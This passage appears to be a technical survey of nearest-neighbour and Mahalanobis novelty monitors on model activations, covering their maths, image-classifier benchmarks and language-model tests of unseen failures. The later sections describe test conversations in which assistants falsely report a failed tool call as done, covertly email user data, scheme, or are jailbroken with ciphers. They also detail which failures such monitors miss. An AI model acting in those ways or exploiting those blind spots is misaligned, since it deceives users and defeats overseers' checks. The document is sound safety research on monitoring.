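The 4,095 uninformative coordinates add so much noise that detection falls almost to the false-alarm rate. With a larger shift of $s = 20$, the typical distance rises by only about 2.4%, but benign lengths vary so little that a distance monitor could still detect up to 97% of the harmful runs.

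The coordinate test has an unfair advantage because its designer knows which coordinate to check. A designer who doesn't know could score each activation by its most extreme coordinate. At a 1% false-alarm rate, this catches about 61% of the runs with $s = 5$ in 4,096 dimensions. But if harmful runs have every coordinate shifted by 0.25, this score catches under 2% of them, whereas straight-line distance could catch up to 67%. The better score depends on how harmful runs differ from benign ones, which the designer can't learn from benign runs alone.

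### How real activations differ

The coordinates of real activations are not all equal in size, and many rise and fall together because the network computes them all from the same input. The intrinsic dimension of the data, roughly the number of independent ways they vary, can be far smaller than the number of coordinates. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) offers low intrinsic dimension as a possible reason why nearest-neighbour classifiers remain reasonably accurate on data with many coordinates.

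To test how much these dependencies matter, François and colleagues took data sets with 34 to more than 8,000 coordinates, including sound recordings and infrared spectra of meat, and shuffled each coordinate separately across examples. This kept each coordinate's distribution but destroyed the relationships between coordinates. After shuffling, distances concentrated about as much as in random data of the same size. Before shuffling, they concentrated only about as much as in a small subset of the coordinates.

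Low intrinsic dimension can make detection much easier. If benign activations vary in only ten directions, a harmful run that moves a distance of 5 in a direction perpendicular to all ten is at least 5 away from every reference point, because benign runs don't vary in that direction. Real activations usually vary a little in every direction, so the advantage depends on how large the harmful movement is compared with that variation.

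Unequal variances also reduce concentration. If the coordinates are independent and normal with variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$, the calculation for the standard normal case gives a relative spread of about $1/\sqrt{2d_{\text{eff}}}$, where

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

is an effective dimension. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and 4,095 others have a standard deviation of 1, the effective dimension is about 2. Language models often do have a few coordinates whose values are many times larger than the rest.

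A distance can have high contrast without being useful. In this example, the contrast is high, but most of it comes from one coordinate. The benign runs with the most extreme values of that coordinate have few neighbours nearby, so they get the highest scores and raise the threshold. A harmful run that changes one of the smaller coordinates must then change it a lot to trigger an alarm.

An operator can estimate the effective dimension from the distances between reference activations. For example, a relative spread of 10% in those distances corresponds to about 50 independent coordinates of equal variance. Measuring this on the monitored model is better than using a figure from another model. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) found strong concentration in 1,024-dimensional embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole texts. But embedding models learn to arrange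 texts by similarity, so a layer inside a chat model may have a different geometry.

Another high-dimensional effect is the appearance of hubs, stored points that are among the nearest neighbours of very many other points. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) studied them in detail. To see how hubs arise, write the squared distance from a query $q$ to a stored point $y$ as

$$\lVert q - y \rVert^2 = \lVert q \rVert^2 + \lVert y \rVert^2 - 2\,q \cdot y.$$

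The middle term, $\lVert y \rVert^2$, is the same for every query. In the standard normal example with 4,096 coordinates, it has a standard deviation of about 91. If a stored point's squared length is two standard deviations below average, this term reduces its squared distance to every query by about 181. The squared distances from one query to all the stored points have a standard deviation of only about 157, so this point will be among the nearest for a large share of queries.

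Hubs weaken the intuition behind a novelty score. If a harmful run's nearest neighbours are hubs, a moderate distance to them is poor evidence that the trusted runs included anything similar. Setting $k$ above one protects against a single stray point but not against dozens of hubs.

### Changing the distance, and what it costs

Differences in length can badly distort a distance score, and rescaling every activation to length one removes them. In the standard normal example, an all-zero activation is about 64 from every reference point, while benign activations are about 90.5 from one another. The all-zero activation would therefore get an exceptionally low novelty score, even though no benign run produces an activation near zero.

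Sun and colleagues observed that, in real networks, unfamiliar images tend to produce shorter activations than familiar ones. In one of their tests, at a 5% false-alarm rate, rescaling activations to the same length cut the share of unfamiliar images the detector missed from about 99% to 38%. But after rescaling, the detector can't catch a harmful run whose activations differ from benign ones only in length. An operator who wants to use length too can monitor it separately, as long as the two alarms together stay within the allowed false-alarm rate.

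Rescaling activations to length one doesn't remove concentration, because the angles between them concentrate too. The squared distance between two rescaled activations is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. In *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, Lopez Fune (2026) derives that the cosine between independent random vectors centred on zero typically differs from zero by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. For 4,096 coordinates that is about 0.016, so almost all pairs of such vectors are close to a right angle.

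Whitening addresses unequal variances. It subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the reference activations, then rotates and rescales the space so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions correlate. After whitening, the straight-line distance from the mean is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$\sqrt{(z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the reference activations. In the example with one dominant coordinate, whitening would stop that coordinate from drowning out the rest. The gain can be large on real data: in a comparison of harmless and toxic texts by Ganguly and colleagues, it raised the AUROC from 0.733 to 0.944.

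A covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and the operator has to estimate them all from the reference set. With 4,096 or fewer reference runs, the matrix has no inverse, because the runs leave at least one direction with no variation. With somewhat more runs, the inverse exists but is unreliable, because some directions seem to have almost no variance by chance and whitening magnifies them enormously. The operator can add a small constant to every variance or discard the directions with the least variance, but either fix adds a setting to choose.

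Whitening also makes distances concentrate again. François and colleagues prove that distances between points with independent coordinates concentrate once each coordinate has the same variance, even if the original variances were very different. In the example, whitening raises the effective dimension from about 2 to 4,096. The dominant coordinate no longer hides a shift in a small one, but the shift now has to stand out against the combined noise of all the other coordinates, as in the last row of the table.

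Projection reduces that noise by keeping only some directions. If an operator keeps ten whitened directions and one of them contains the five-standard-deviation shift, the possible detection rate rises from 2% to 87%. If none of them contains it, the detection rate drops to 1%, the same as the false-alarm rate. Operators usually keep the directions in which benign activations vary most, but harmful runs may not differ in those directions. Choosing directions at random doesn't solve this, because each contains only a tiny part of the shift. The operator has to fit the projection, like the mean and covariance, without using the calibration runs.

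Choosing $k$ involves a similar compromise. A small $k$ makes the score sensitive to stray reference points, while a large $k$ gives high novelty scores to rare kinds of benign run. Suppose the reference set holds 10,000 trusted runs, about 30 of them in Swahili. With $k = 10$, the tenth-nearest neighbour of a new Swahili run is one of those 30. With $k = 50$, the fiftieth-nearest must be in another language, so the run may look novel even though the reference set contains many runs like it.

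A larger reference set helps cover such rare cases but brings neighbours only slightly closer. Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo (2019), in *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection*, assume that the probability of a benign point falling within a small distance $r$ of another grows at least as fast as $r^b$, where $b$ acts as the intrinsic dimension. If it grows at exactly that rate, the $k$-th neighbour distance shrinks like $(k/n)^{1/b}$ with $n$ reference points, so halving the distance takes $2^b$ times as many points. That is about a thousand times as many for $b = 10$ and about $10^{15}$ for $b = 50$. The same slow rate means that a much smaller reference set can work nearly as well. Sun and colleagues found that detection got only slightly worse when they kept 1% of their reference images and reduced $k$ in proportion.

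A monitor can also scale each distance locally, by dividing a point's neighbour distance by the typical neighbour distances of its neighbours. This helps if some kinds of benign run are more spread out than others. Gu and colleagues compared plain and locally scaled scores on ordinary data sets rather than network activations. On data with 4,970 coordinates, the plain $k$-th neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.54, barely above chance, and the best locally scaled score had 0.71. On cancer data with 30 coordinates, the plain distance had 0.98 and the same locally scaled score had 0.69. In their tests the anomalies were mixed in with the reference data, which makes the task harder than it is for a monitor with a clean reference set.

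### Neighbour distance as a measure of density

There is a theoretical reason to expect neighbour distances to work, because they estimate probability density. If a ball of radius $r_k(z)$ around an activation $z$ contains $k$ of the $n$ reference points, the density of benign activations near $z$ is approximately

$$\hat f(z) = \frac{k}{n\,V_d\,r_k(z)^d},$$

where $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. A larger distance means a lower estimated density, so ranking runs by distance is the same as ranking them by estimated rarity.

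Zhao and Saligrama (2009), in *Anomaly Detection with Score functions based on Nearest Neighbor Graphs*, connect this to the best possible test. Let $f_0$ be the benign density and $f_1$ the density of anomalies. Among all tests with the same false-alarm rate, the test that detects the most anomalies flags the points where $f_1/f_0$ is largest. If anomalies are equally likely to fall anywhere, $f_1$ is constant and the test flags the points where $f_0$ is lowest. The ideal p-value of a new point $z$ is then the probability that a benign point has a density no higher than $f_0(z)$.

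They estimate it by the share of trusted points whose $k$-th neighbour distance is at least as large as the new point's. This is nearly the conformal p-value, without the extra 1. They prove that the estimate converges to the ideal p-value as the number of trusted points $n$ grows, if the points are independent draws and the benign density is smooth and stays above some positive minimum wherever it isn't zero. They found that a $k$ of around $n^{2/5}$ generally worked well, which is about 16 for a thousand trusted points and 250 for a million.

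For a calibrated monitor, these assumptions matter only for detection. One problem is slow convergence in high dimensions. With $m$ reference points, part of the error in the proof shrinks like $m^{-6/(5d)}$. For a million points, this factor is about 0.19 in ten dimensions but 0.996 in 4,096 dimensions, where the points barely reduce this part of the error. If the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface and the monitor measures distances along it, the surface's dimension replaces $d$ in the formula. This is another reason intrinsic dimension matters, although finding distances along an unknown surface is hard.

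The more serious problem is the assumption about anomalies. Sun and colleagues make a similar one in their theorem, where unfamiliar inputs are equally likely to appear anywhere outside the region of high benign density. Harmful runs of a language model are unlikely to be spread out like this, because a random point in activation space would be unlike anything the model computes. Harmful runs contain ordinary words, follow familiar formats and are processed by the same network, so their activations probably stay close to those of benign runs.

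In the standard normal example, the harmful density is the benign density moved by $s$ along the first coordinate $z_1$, and the ratio of the two is

$$\frac{f_1(z)}{f_0(z)} = e^{s z_1 - s^2/2}.$$

The best test therefore uses only the first coordinate. Ranking by density is the best test against uniform anomalies, but with 4,096 coordinates it catches only 2% of these harmful runs. It also ranks the all-zero activation as the least anomalous, because the benign density is highest there. The only reason no benign run lands near that point is that the region around it is so small.

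Whitening divides every density by the same constant, so with unlimited reference data it would not change which points are rarest. It can help only because a finite reference set gives a poor estimate of density, and reshaping the space may improve that estimate.

### When a layer erases the difference

No distance can separate two inputs that a layer maps to the same activation, a problem called representation collapse. For example, many networks contain units that replace negative numbers with zero, so $-1$ and $-5$ both become 0. If benign and harmful inputs differ only in how negative these numbers are, their activations are identical after this step, and the monitor flags harmful runs at the same rate as benign ones.

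Training can encourage collapse, where different inputs produce the same activations at a layer, because preserving details irrelevant to the task often doesn't improve performance. A classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs may discard information about whether a photograph was taken indoors. Collapse may also be partial, leaving a difference much smaller than the ordinary variation between benign runs. A novel input can then look entirely familiar at that layer.

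An earlier layer may still contain the difference between the two runs. Reading a later layer can't help if the collapse affects everything that layer receives. But later layers in a transformer combine information from many tokens, so two runs with the same last-token activation in one layer may have different ones in the next if their activations at earlier tokens still differed. Collapse in the single vector that the monitor reads is therefore more common than collapse in the whole network. An operator can guard against the first kind by monitoring several layers or tokens, but this adds noise or leaves each one a smaller share of the allowed false-alarm rate.

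The limit from the previous section, that no layer can beat an ideal observer of the same input, also holds for all the activations together. Gao writes it as

$$I(Y; A \mid O) = 0,$$

where $O$ is everything visible when the monitor reads the activation $A$, and $Y$ is whatever the monitor is trying to predict, such as a harmful action. In words, $A$ adds no information about $Y$ for an observer who already knows $O$.

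The network can still make the information in its input much easier to use. Suppose the 4,096 standard normal numbers are the input and a layer outputs only the first. This layer adds no information and discards most of its input, but a distance monitor reading its output would catch about 99% of the harmful runs with $s = 5$, compared with at most 2% for a monitor reading the input. If the layer instead dropped the first number and kept the other 4,095, a monitor reading its output would catch 1%.

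The limit applies only when $O$ includes everything the network used. If a text monitor receives the user's message but not the hidden instructions or retrieved documents the model received, the activations may well contain information that the text monitor lacks. In a fair comparison between a text monitor and an activation monitor, the text monitor receives the same input as the model.

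## Evidence from image classifiers

Researchers developed neighbour-based monitors mainly on image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Novel inputs are easy to produce for these networks. A researcher can train a network on handwritten digits, show it letters and count how often the monitor raises an alarm. Such tests measure how well a monitor detects unfamiliar classes, not harmful behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence about safety monitors. But researchers have run them for years on shared data sets, and they cover many more networks and scores than the tests on language models do.

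### Counting neighbours with the wrong label

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, combined stored activations, nearest neighbours and conformal p-values in one method. They designed it mainly to defend against images subtly altered by an attacker, but they also tested it on ordinary unfamiliar images.

The method stores the activations of every training image at every layer. For a new image $x$, it finds the $k$ training images with the most similar activations at each layer and looks up their labels. It then scores each candidate label $j$ by counting the neighbours that have a different label:

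$$s(x, j) = \sum_{\lambda=1}^{l} \#\{i \in \Omega_\lambda(x) : i \neq j\}$$

where $l$ is the number of layers and $\Omega_\lambda(x)$ is the list of the $k$ neighbours' labels at layer $\lambda$. Calibration images get the same score, using their true labels. The p-value of label $j$ is the share of calibration scores that are at least as large as $s(x, j)$. The method predicts the label with the largest p-value and calls that p-value the credibility of the prediction.

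Suppose a network has three layers and $k = 75$. For a new image and the label "7", 30 neighbours have a label other than "7" at the first layer, 10 at the second and 2 at the third, so the score is 42 out of 225. If 300 of 750 calibration images score 42 or more, the p-value of "7" is 40%. If every other digit has a lower p-value, the method predicts a 7 with a credibility of 40%.

Papernot and McDaniel tested three networks, one trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), one on photographed house numbers (SVHN) and one on 43 kinds of traffic sign (GTSRB). They used $k = 75$ and held out 750 test images for calibration on each digit task and 850 on the traffic-sign task. Replacing each network's predictions with those of the neighbour method changed accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. They then tested the digit networks on images from other data sets and on familiar images rotated by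 45 degrees. The table compares the average credibility with the average softmax confidence, the probability that the network assigns to its top class.

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Credibility | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Letters in computer fonts | 6% | 33% |
| MNIST | Rotated digits | 9% | 31% |
| SVHN | Photos of objects and animals | 15% | 52% |
| SVHN | Rotated house numbers | 18% | 33% |

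The two columns are on different scales. Softmax confidence was almost always above 80% on ordinary test images, whereas a valid p-value for the true label averages only about 50% on familiar images, or more if there are many ties. Both measures therefore dropped sharply on unfamiliar images, and the lower credibility values alone are not enough to show that credibility separates familiar from unfamiliar images better than softmax confidence does.

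The detection rate also can't be determined from an average. If the average credibility is 6%, every letter could have got 6%, and an alarm at 5% would catch none of them. But it's also possible that 88% of the letters got 0% and the rest got 50%, and then the same alarm would catch 88%.

The false-alarm bound concerns familiar images, so low average credibility on unfamiliar ones does not test it. The bound does apply to this method if the p-value includes the extra 1 for the new image. Credibility is the largest of the p-values, so a familiar image can have a credibility of at most $\alpha$ only if the p-value of its true label is also at most $\alpha$. The rank proof limits how often that happens. Papernot and McDaniel left out the extra 1, so with 750 calibration images, up to about one familiar image in 751 could get a credibility of zero.

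The score depends on whether the neighbours' labels agree, not on how far away the neighbours are. An image of static could land far from all the training images and still have 75 nearest neighbours that are all 8s at every layer, which would give it a score of zero and the highest possible credibility. A badly written 4 with both 4s and 9s close by would get low credibility. The score also requires a fixed list of labels, which a language model that writes free text doesn't have.

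The training examples nearest to an input can help a person understand a prediction. A widely used network classified a photo of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball", and the ten nearest training images in that class all showed basketball players. After Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the ball, the prediction changed to "racket" and the nearest images showed tennis players. A reviewer could similarly examine an alarm by looking at the trusted runs closest to the one that triggered it.

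### Traffic signs and a robot

*Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Boursinos and Koutsoukos, 2020) applied the idea to cyber-physical systems, such as cars and robots, in which software controls physical parts. It used only the penultimate layer, the last before the network's output, and $k = 15$. The monitor lists every label with a p-value above $\alpha$. If the list has one label, the system can act on it. If it has several, the monitor raises an alarm. An empty list suggests that the input may be out-of-distribution.

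The conformal guarantee here bounds the chance that the list omits the true label. An empty list always omits it, so on familiar inputs empty lists occur at a rate of at most $\alpha$. The guarantee does not bound the rate of alarms from lists with several labels. With $\alpha = 1\%$, the list omitted the true label for 1.1% of traffic signs and had several labels for 3.5%. For a robot that chose among four movements using 24 ultrasound readings, the list omitted the true label for 0.9% of inputs but had several labels for 63%. The robot's network was right only 86.8% of the time, and the monitor could keep omissions near 1% only by raising alarms on most inputs.

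Activations were much more useful than raw inputs. At $\alpha = 2\%$, a monitor that measured distances between traffic-sign pixels produced several labels for 76.5% of images, compared with 0.2% for the one that used activations. The pixel monitor also took about 12 times as long. All the test data came from the same two data sets as the training data, so the experiment did not measure how often the monitors detect unfamiliar inputs. Boursinos and Koutsoukos also assume that examples are independent and come from a single distribution. A random split of a data set comes much closer to meeting this assumption than successive readings from a robot following a wall.

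### From labels to distances

The detector of Sun and colleagues, which supplies the main novelty score for activation monitors, still uses distance but doesn't need labels. It measures distance on penultimate activations rescaled to length one and sets the threshold at the distance within which 95% of familiar images fall. Sun and colleagues report the share of unfamiliar images that also fall within that distance. Subtracting this share from 100% gives the detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate.

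Their main comparison was with the Mahalanobis distance, which assumes that the activations of each class follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. They tested this assumption and found that it did not hold. The table gives average detection rates for networks trained on CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photos in ten classes) and ImageNet (1.2 million photos in 1,000 classes). Contrastive training pulls images of the same class together in activation space and pushes different classes apart.

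| Network | Neighbour distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 71% | 62% |
| CIFAR-10, contrastive training | 89% | 83% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 45% | 13% |
| ImageNet, contrastive training | 62% | 37% |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 62% | 37% |

Detection rates varied widely around these averages. On the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, the Mahalanobis distance caught 91% of house-number images but about 17% of photos of places, while neighbour distance caught 72% and 52%. On the ordinarily trained ImageNet network, neighbour distance caught 89% of close-up textures but only 22% of places. Its average AUROC there was 0.84, slightly below the 0.86 of a simple score computed from the network's outputs. Much of the later success therefore came from training that made the activations more compact.

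The best $k$ on ImageNet was 1,000, roughly the number of training images per class. With 1% of the reference images and a $k$ of 10, detection dropped only from 61.5% to 60.8%. Averaging the distances to the nearest $k$ images worked about as well as using the $k$-th alone. Rescaling mattered far more than any of these choices. Capping unusually large activations raised average detection from 62% to 74%.

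Locally scaled distances did worse than plain distances on these activations, although Gu and colleagues had found local scaling better on some ordinary data with thousands of coordinates. With the contrastive CIFAR-10 network, a standard locally scaled score caught 60% of unfamiliar images, while the plain distance caught 89%.

An operator could get the false-alarm bound by setting the threshold by ranks on separate calibration images. With thousands of these images, the detection rates would be much the same. But a 5% false-alarm rate is far too high for a busy service. A stricter target would lower the detection rates, and we can't tell by how much from an average detection rate at 5%.

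### Near and far novelty

Images of letters are more like images of digits than a photo of a forest is, so they are harder for a detector trained on digits to flag as novel. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard cases can make a detector look better than it is. *OpenOOD* (2022), a shared benchmark for novelty detectors, therefore separates near novelty, where only the class is new, from far novelty, where the style or type of image also changes. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, other small photos of objects count as near novelty, and house numbers and textures count as far novelty.

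*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods under common conditions and found that none was best everywhere. Neighbour distance did very well on small data sets but had no clear advantage on large ones. The next table gives its AUROC from those tests and its false-alarm rate when 95% of the unfamiliar images are caught, which *OODD* (2025) lists for the same benchmark. Zhang and colleagues count unfamiliar images as positives, so "false positive rate" here means the rate of false alarms, whereas Sun and colleagues use the same term for the rate of misses.

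| Familiar data | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | False alarms to catch 95%, near | False alarms to catch 95%, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 34% | 24% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.82 | 0.93 | 60% | 27% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.71 | 0.90 | 71% | 34% |

As the number of familiar classes grew, far novelty stayed about equally easy to rank, but near novelty became much harder. Some of that gap comes from how Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet test sets into near and far, which was by how hard they were for detectors. The comparison between methods doesn't have this problem. With 1,000 classes, neighbour distance scored higher than softmax confidence on far novelty (0.90 against 0.85) but lower on near novelty (0.71 against 0.76). The relative Mahalanobis distance takes an image's distance to the closest class and subtracts its distance to the training data as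 a whole. It scored 0.77 on near novelty, compared with 0.55 for the plain Mahalanobis distance.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a harder test that counts blurred or restyled pictures of familiar classes as familiar, even though these alterations change the model's activations. They found it a significant challenge for every current method.

The 1,000-class results come from ResNet-50, an old network, and stronger networks have improved detection. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared several networks pretrained on large image collections, without tuning them further. DINOv2, which was trained on unlabelled images, beat the others by a large margin when novelty was scored by neighbour distance. The paper's test sets were nature photos, scenes and textures, and all but the scenes count as far novelty in the newer benchmark.

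By 2026, several older benchmarks had become fairly easy for the best combinations of network and detector. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors, including neighbour distance, on EVA02-L, a strong network. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best detector for each test set caught 99% of unfamiliar plants and 83% of the images in NINCO, one of the two near-novelty sets in the newer OpenOOD benchmark.

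They then built a harder test from errors in ImageNet itself, using 655 validation images that people had given one of the 1,000 labels although they show something else. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, but was labelled as an electric ray. The best detection rate on these images was 35% with EVA02-L, with a margin of error under four percentage points, and 36% across eight networks trained or tuned on ImageNet labels. These images resemble a failure that looks normal more closely than plants or textures do, because each one had already passed a human check.

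At that false-alarm rate, a Mahalanobis distance on activations rescaled to length one, in its plain or relative form, was the best detector for six of the eight networks. Neighbour distance wasn't the best for any of the eight. Sun and colleagues found in 2022 that neighbour distance outperformed the Mahalanobis distance, but at least on the ordinarily trained networks, they tested a Mahalanobis version without this rescaling. Their result is therefore no reason to rule out the Mahalanobis distance today.

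### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that better scores can't fix the underlying problem, which is that a distance between activations shows only whether the network represents an input unusually, while a detector should establish whether the input came from a different distribution. A network trained to tell cars from trucks doesn't need to learn what distinguishes a dog from a truck to do this, so it may represent the dog as a typical truck.

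In one test, a network trained on images of airplanes, cats and trucks was shown images of dogs. The activations for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs as novel with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

To measure how common this is, they trained a linear classifier on labelled activations from both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector wouldn't have. They treat the gap between this classifier's AUROC and a perfect score as error that no detector can remove. For the largest DINOv2 network, the gap was still over 5 percentage points on ImageNet-OOD, a set of near-novel photos. Calling this gap irreducible is a little strong, since a nonlinear detector might find differences that a linear one misses.

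Even if a real network's activations do differ, the difference may lie in a few directions among many irrelevant ones, as with the one shifted coordinate among thousands. Li and colleagues used unfamiliar images to choose which directions to keep. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the directions that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

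A more accurate model of the familiar data does not necessarily improve detection either. In one of their examples, familiar data follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar data an equally wide one around 2. Scoring points by how improbable they are under the true familiar curve gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A model wrongly centred far to the left ranks points from left to right and gets 0.92. On real ImageNet activations, detection improved steadily as they replaced the fitted covariance with one that treats all directions alike. Whitening, which helped Ganguly and colleagues with toxic text, can therefore also make detection worse.

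Training on more data generally helps, according to Li and colleagues, though slowly for near novelty. Rozumnyi and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.96 on ImageNet-OOD with EVA02-L, above the ceiling that the linear classifier set for DINOv2. But EVA02-L had trained on labels from ImageNet-21k, the larger collection that supplied ImageNet-OOD's photos, so the network may already have seen the classes that were new to the detector.

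Another response is to show the network some unfamiliar examples during training. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with an extra "other" class made up of cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly put bottles and cans in "other", but not hamsters and mice, which resemble the familiar classes more. Training a network to be unsure about a broad set of outliers improved detection on most benchmarks but lowered accuracy on distorted versions of familiar images by more than 10 percentage points.

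Some apparent detector failures come from errors in the benchmark. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) found a benchmark that treated memos as novel even though both the network's training data and the detector's reference data included them, so the detector was correct to score them as familiar. After he removed memos from both data sets and retrained the network, the AUROC of neighbour distance rose from 0.634 to 0.924. A low score therefore does not always show that the task is misconceived, but his corrected tests mostly support that objection. Across 19 settings and seven data sets, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples separated familiar from novel inputs with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such labels matched it.

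Networks that match images with text can partly solve this problem, because an operator can give them names for things outside the familiar classes. With the best such network on the mislabelled ImageNet photos, Rozumnyi and colleagues got a detection rate of 28% from scores that use only the names of the familiar classes. Adding names that a language model suggested as close relatives of each familiar class raised the rate to 49%. With the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, it was 94%. The activations therefore did distinguish the unfamiliar objects from the familiar ones, but detecting most of them required the right names. An operator monitoring for unforeseen failures won't have the correct names, but a list of plausible ones may still help.

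The objection does not affect the conformal bound on false alarms. But even a perfect test of whether an input came from a different distribution would be the wrong test for a safety monitor. Li and colleagues make a similar point about scans from a new hospital, which a good model should handle rather than reject.

Their linear classifier is also a useful diagnostic for anyone with a few known failures. If a classifier trained on those failures separates failures from benign runs on fresh data but the novelty score doesn't, the layer contains the signal, and the operator should change the distance or the projection. If the classifier fails too, it is better to try a different layer.

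## Evidence from language models and agents

A novelty monitor for a language model works well only if harmful runs usually look unusual and harmless runs usually don't. Researchers have tested both conditions, mostly with scores other than plain neighbour distance, and neither holds reliably.

### Failures left out of training

The broadest of these tests is MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), the benchmark used for the Swahili result. Existing safety classifiers have been trained on so many kinds of failure that it is hard to find a kind they haven't seen. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own classifiers on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, leaving out seven kinds of failure.

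One kind is jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering a harmful request, for example by writing the request in a simple cipher. Two kinds involve an assistant that deceives the user about the software tools it calls. In one conversation, a call to create a playlist returns an error, but the assistant says the playlist is ready. In another, the user asks whether 17 is a prime number, and the assistant emails the user's data to someone before answering. The other four kinds are code with security holes, scheming (the assistant's written reasoning reveals a hidden malicious goal), extreme flattery, and advice that subtly steers users into harming themselves.

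The novelty score is the Mahalanobis distance of the last token's activation, in the final layer, from the activations of safe training conversations. Feng and colleagues add it to the classifier's own score:

$$S(x) = S_{\text{classifier}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{novelty}}(x)$$

They choose the largest weight $\lambda$ that doesn't reduce detection of the familiar kind of unsafe conversation, and set the alarm threshold so that 1% of safe test conversations exceed it. The table gives detection rates for classifiers built on Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model. The last column gives rates for classifiers that have no novelty score but were also trained on the six other kinds of failure.

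| Kind of failure | Classifier alone | With novelty score | Trained on the other six kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 61.2% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 8.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 81.6% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling advice | 82.7% | 87.8% | 88.5% |
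| Average of the seven | 31.3% | 38.1% | 51.8% |

The paper's headline result is a rise in the average detection rate from 38.8% to 44.8%, but that average includes the familiar kind of unsafe conversation, which the classifier already catches about 91% of the time. On the seven unseen kinds alone, the novelty score adds about seven percentage points. It helps most with jailbreaks, whose wording is often strange. None of the methods in the main comparison reached 20% on insecure code or on either kind of tool deception.

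Training on other known failures helped more on average than novelty detection did, partly because some of the test sets resemble each other. For example, adding only the hidden tool calls to the training data raised detection of false claims about tools from under 1% to 28%. Feng and colleagues conclude that more varied training data helps with some unseen failures but can't be relied on. The results for insecure code support this conclusion, since training on six extra kinds of failure raised its detection rate to only 1.9%.

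Their comparison of model sizes better supports novelty detection. A classifier built on a model with 1.5 billion parameters had an average detection rate of 36.7% when two novelty scores were added, slightly above the 36.0% of a plain classifier about twenty times as large. A novelty score may be a good substitute if an operator can't afford a bigger classifier.

The novelty score helps much less when fewer false alarms are allowed. When Feng and colleagues allowed 2% false alarms, the score raised average detection from 44.1% to 56.3%, but at 0.5% it raised detection only from 33.7% to 34.9%. Busy services need false-alarm rates well below 0.5%, and the trend suggests that the score would add little at those rates.

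The gain also depends on which network supplies the activations. The 44.8% comes from activations of the classifier itself, which had already been trained on labelled unsafe conversations. When Feng and colleagues took last-token activations from the original pretrained model instead, average detection was 39.4%, compared with 38.8% for the classifier alone. Most of the benefit therefore disappeared when the network had not been trained on labelled harm, which is a bad sign for a monitor that relies only on trusted runs. Nearly all the benefit also depended on using the last token, since averaging the classifier's activations over all tokens gave 39.3%.

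### Harm that looks familiar

To see why the novelty score helped with some failures more than others, Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of their largest Qwen classifier along the directions in which they vary most. The familiar conversations fell mostly along a line, with safe ones towards one end and unsafe ones towards the other. Flattery and controlling advice fell along the same line, close to the familiar conversations. Tool deception and insecure code fell farther from it, and the novelty score produced the largest relative improvements on these two failures.

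Those improvements were small in absolute terms, though. For this classifier, detection of insecure code rose only from 0% to 3.2%, although detection of jailbreaks rose from 32.0% to 54.2%. To trigger an alarm, a conversation must be farther from the familiar data than 99% of safe conversations. A plot of two or three directions can show that a group is separate from the familiar data, but it may not show that the group's members pass that threshold. Adding the two scores may also reduce detection, because a classifier score that strongly indicates safety can cancel out a fairly high novelty score.

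Feng and colleagues suggest that the network has collapsed distinctions that didn't matter in training. Training on everyday questions did not require the classifier to represent whether a database query is open to attack. They included insecure code as an example of something very different from the training data, but the classifier's activations evidently don't reflect that difference, at least not strongly enough.

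The playlist conversation shows another difficulty with detecting tool deception. The request, the tool call and the cheerful confirmation are all ordinary, and only the combination of an error message and a claim of success is wrong. A score based on one vector for the whole conversation has to pick up that mismatch among hundreds of ordinary words. Perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text, has the same problem when averaged over tokens. It worked much better on flattery, where many of the words were unusual.

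### Novelty that does no harm

The Swahili test uses 500 translated safe conversations to check whether monitors flag inputs that are unfamiliar but harmless. The next table compares how often several monitors flagged these conversations with how well they detected the seven unseen failures. Every monitor's threshold allows 1% false alarms on familiar safe conversations.

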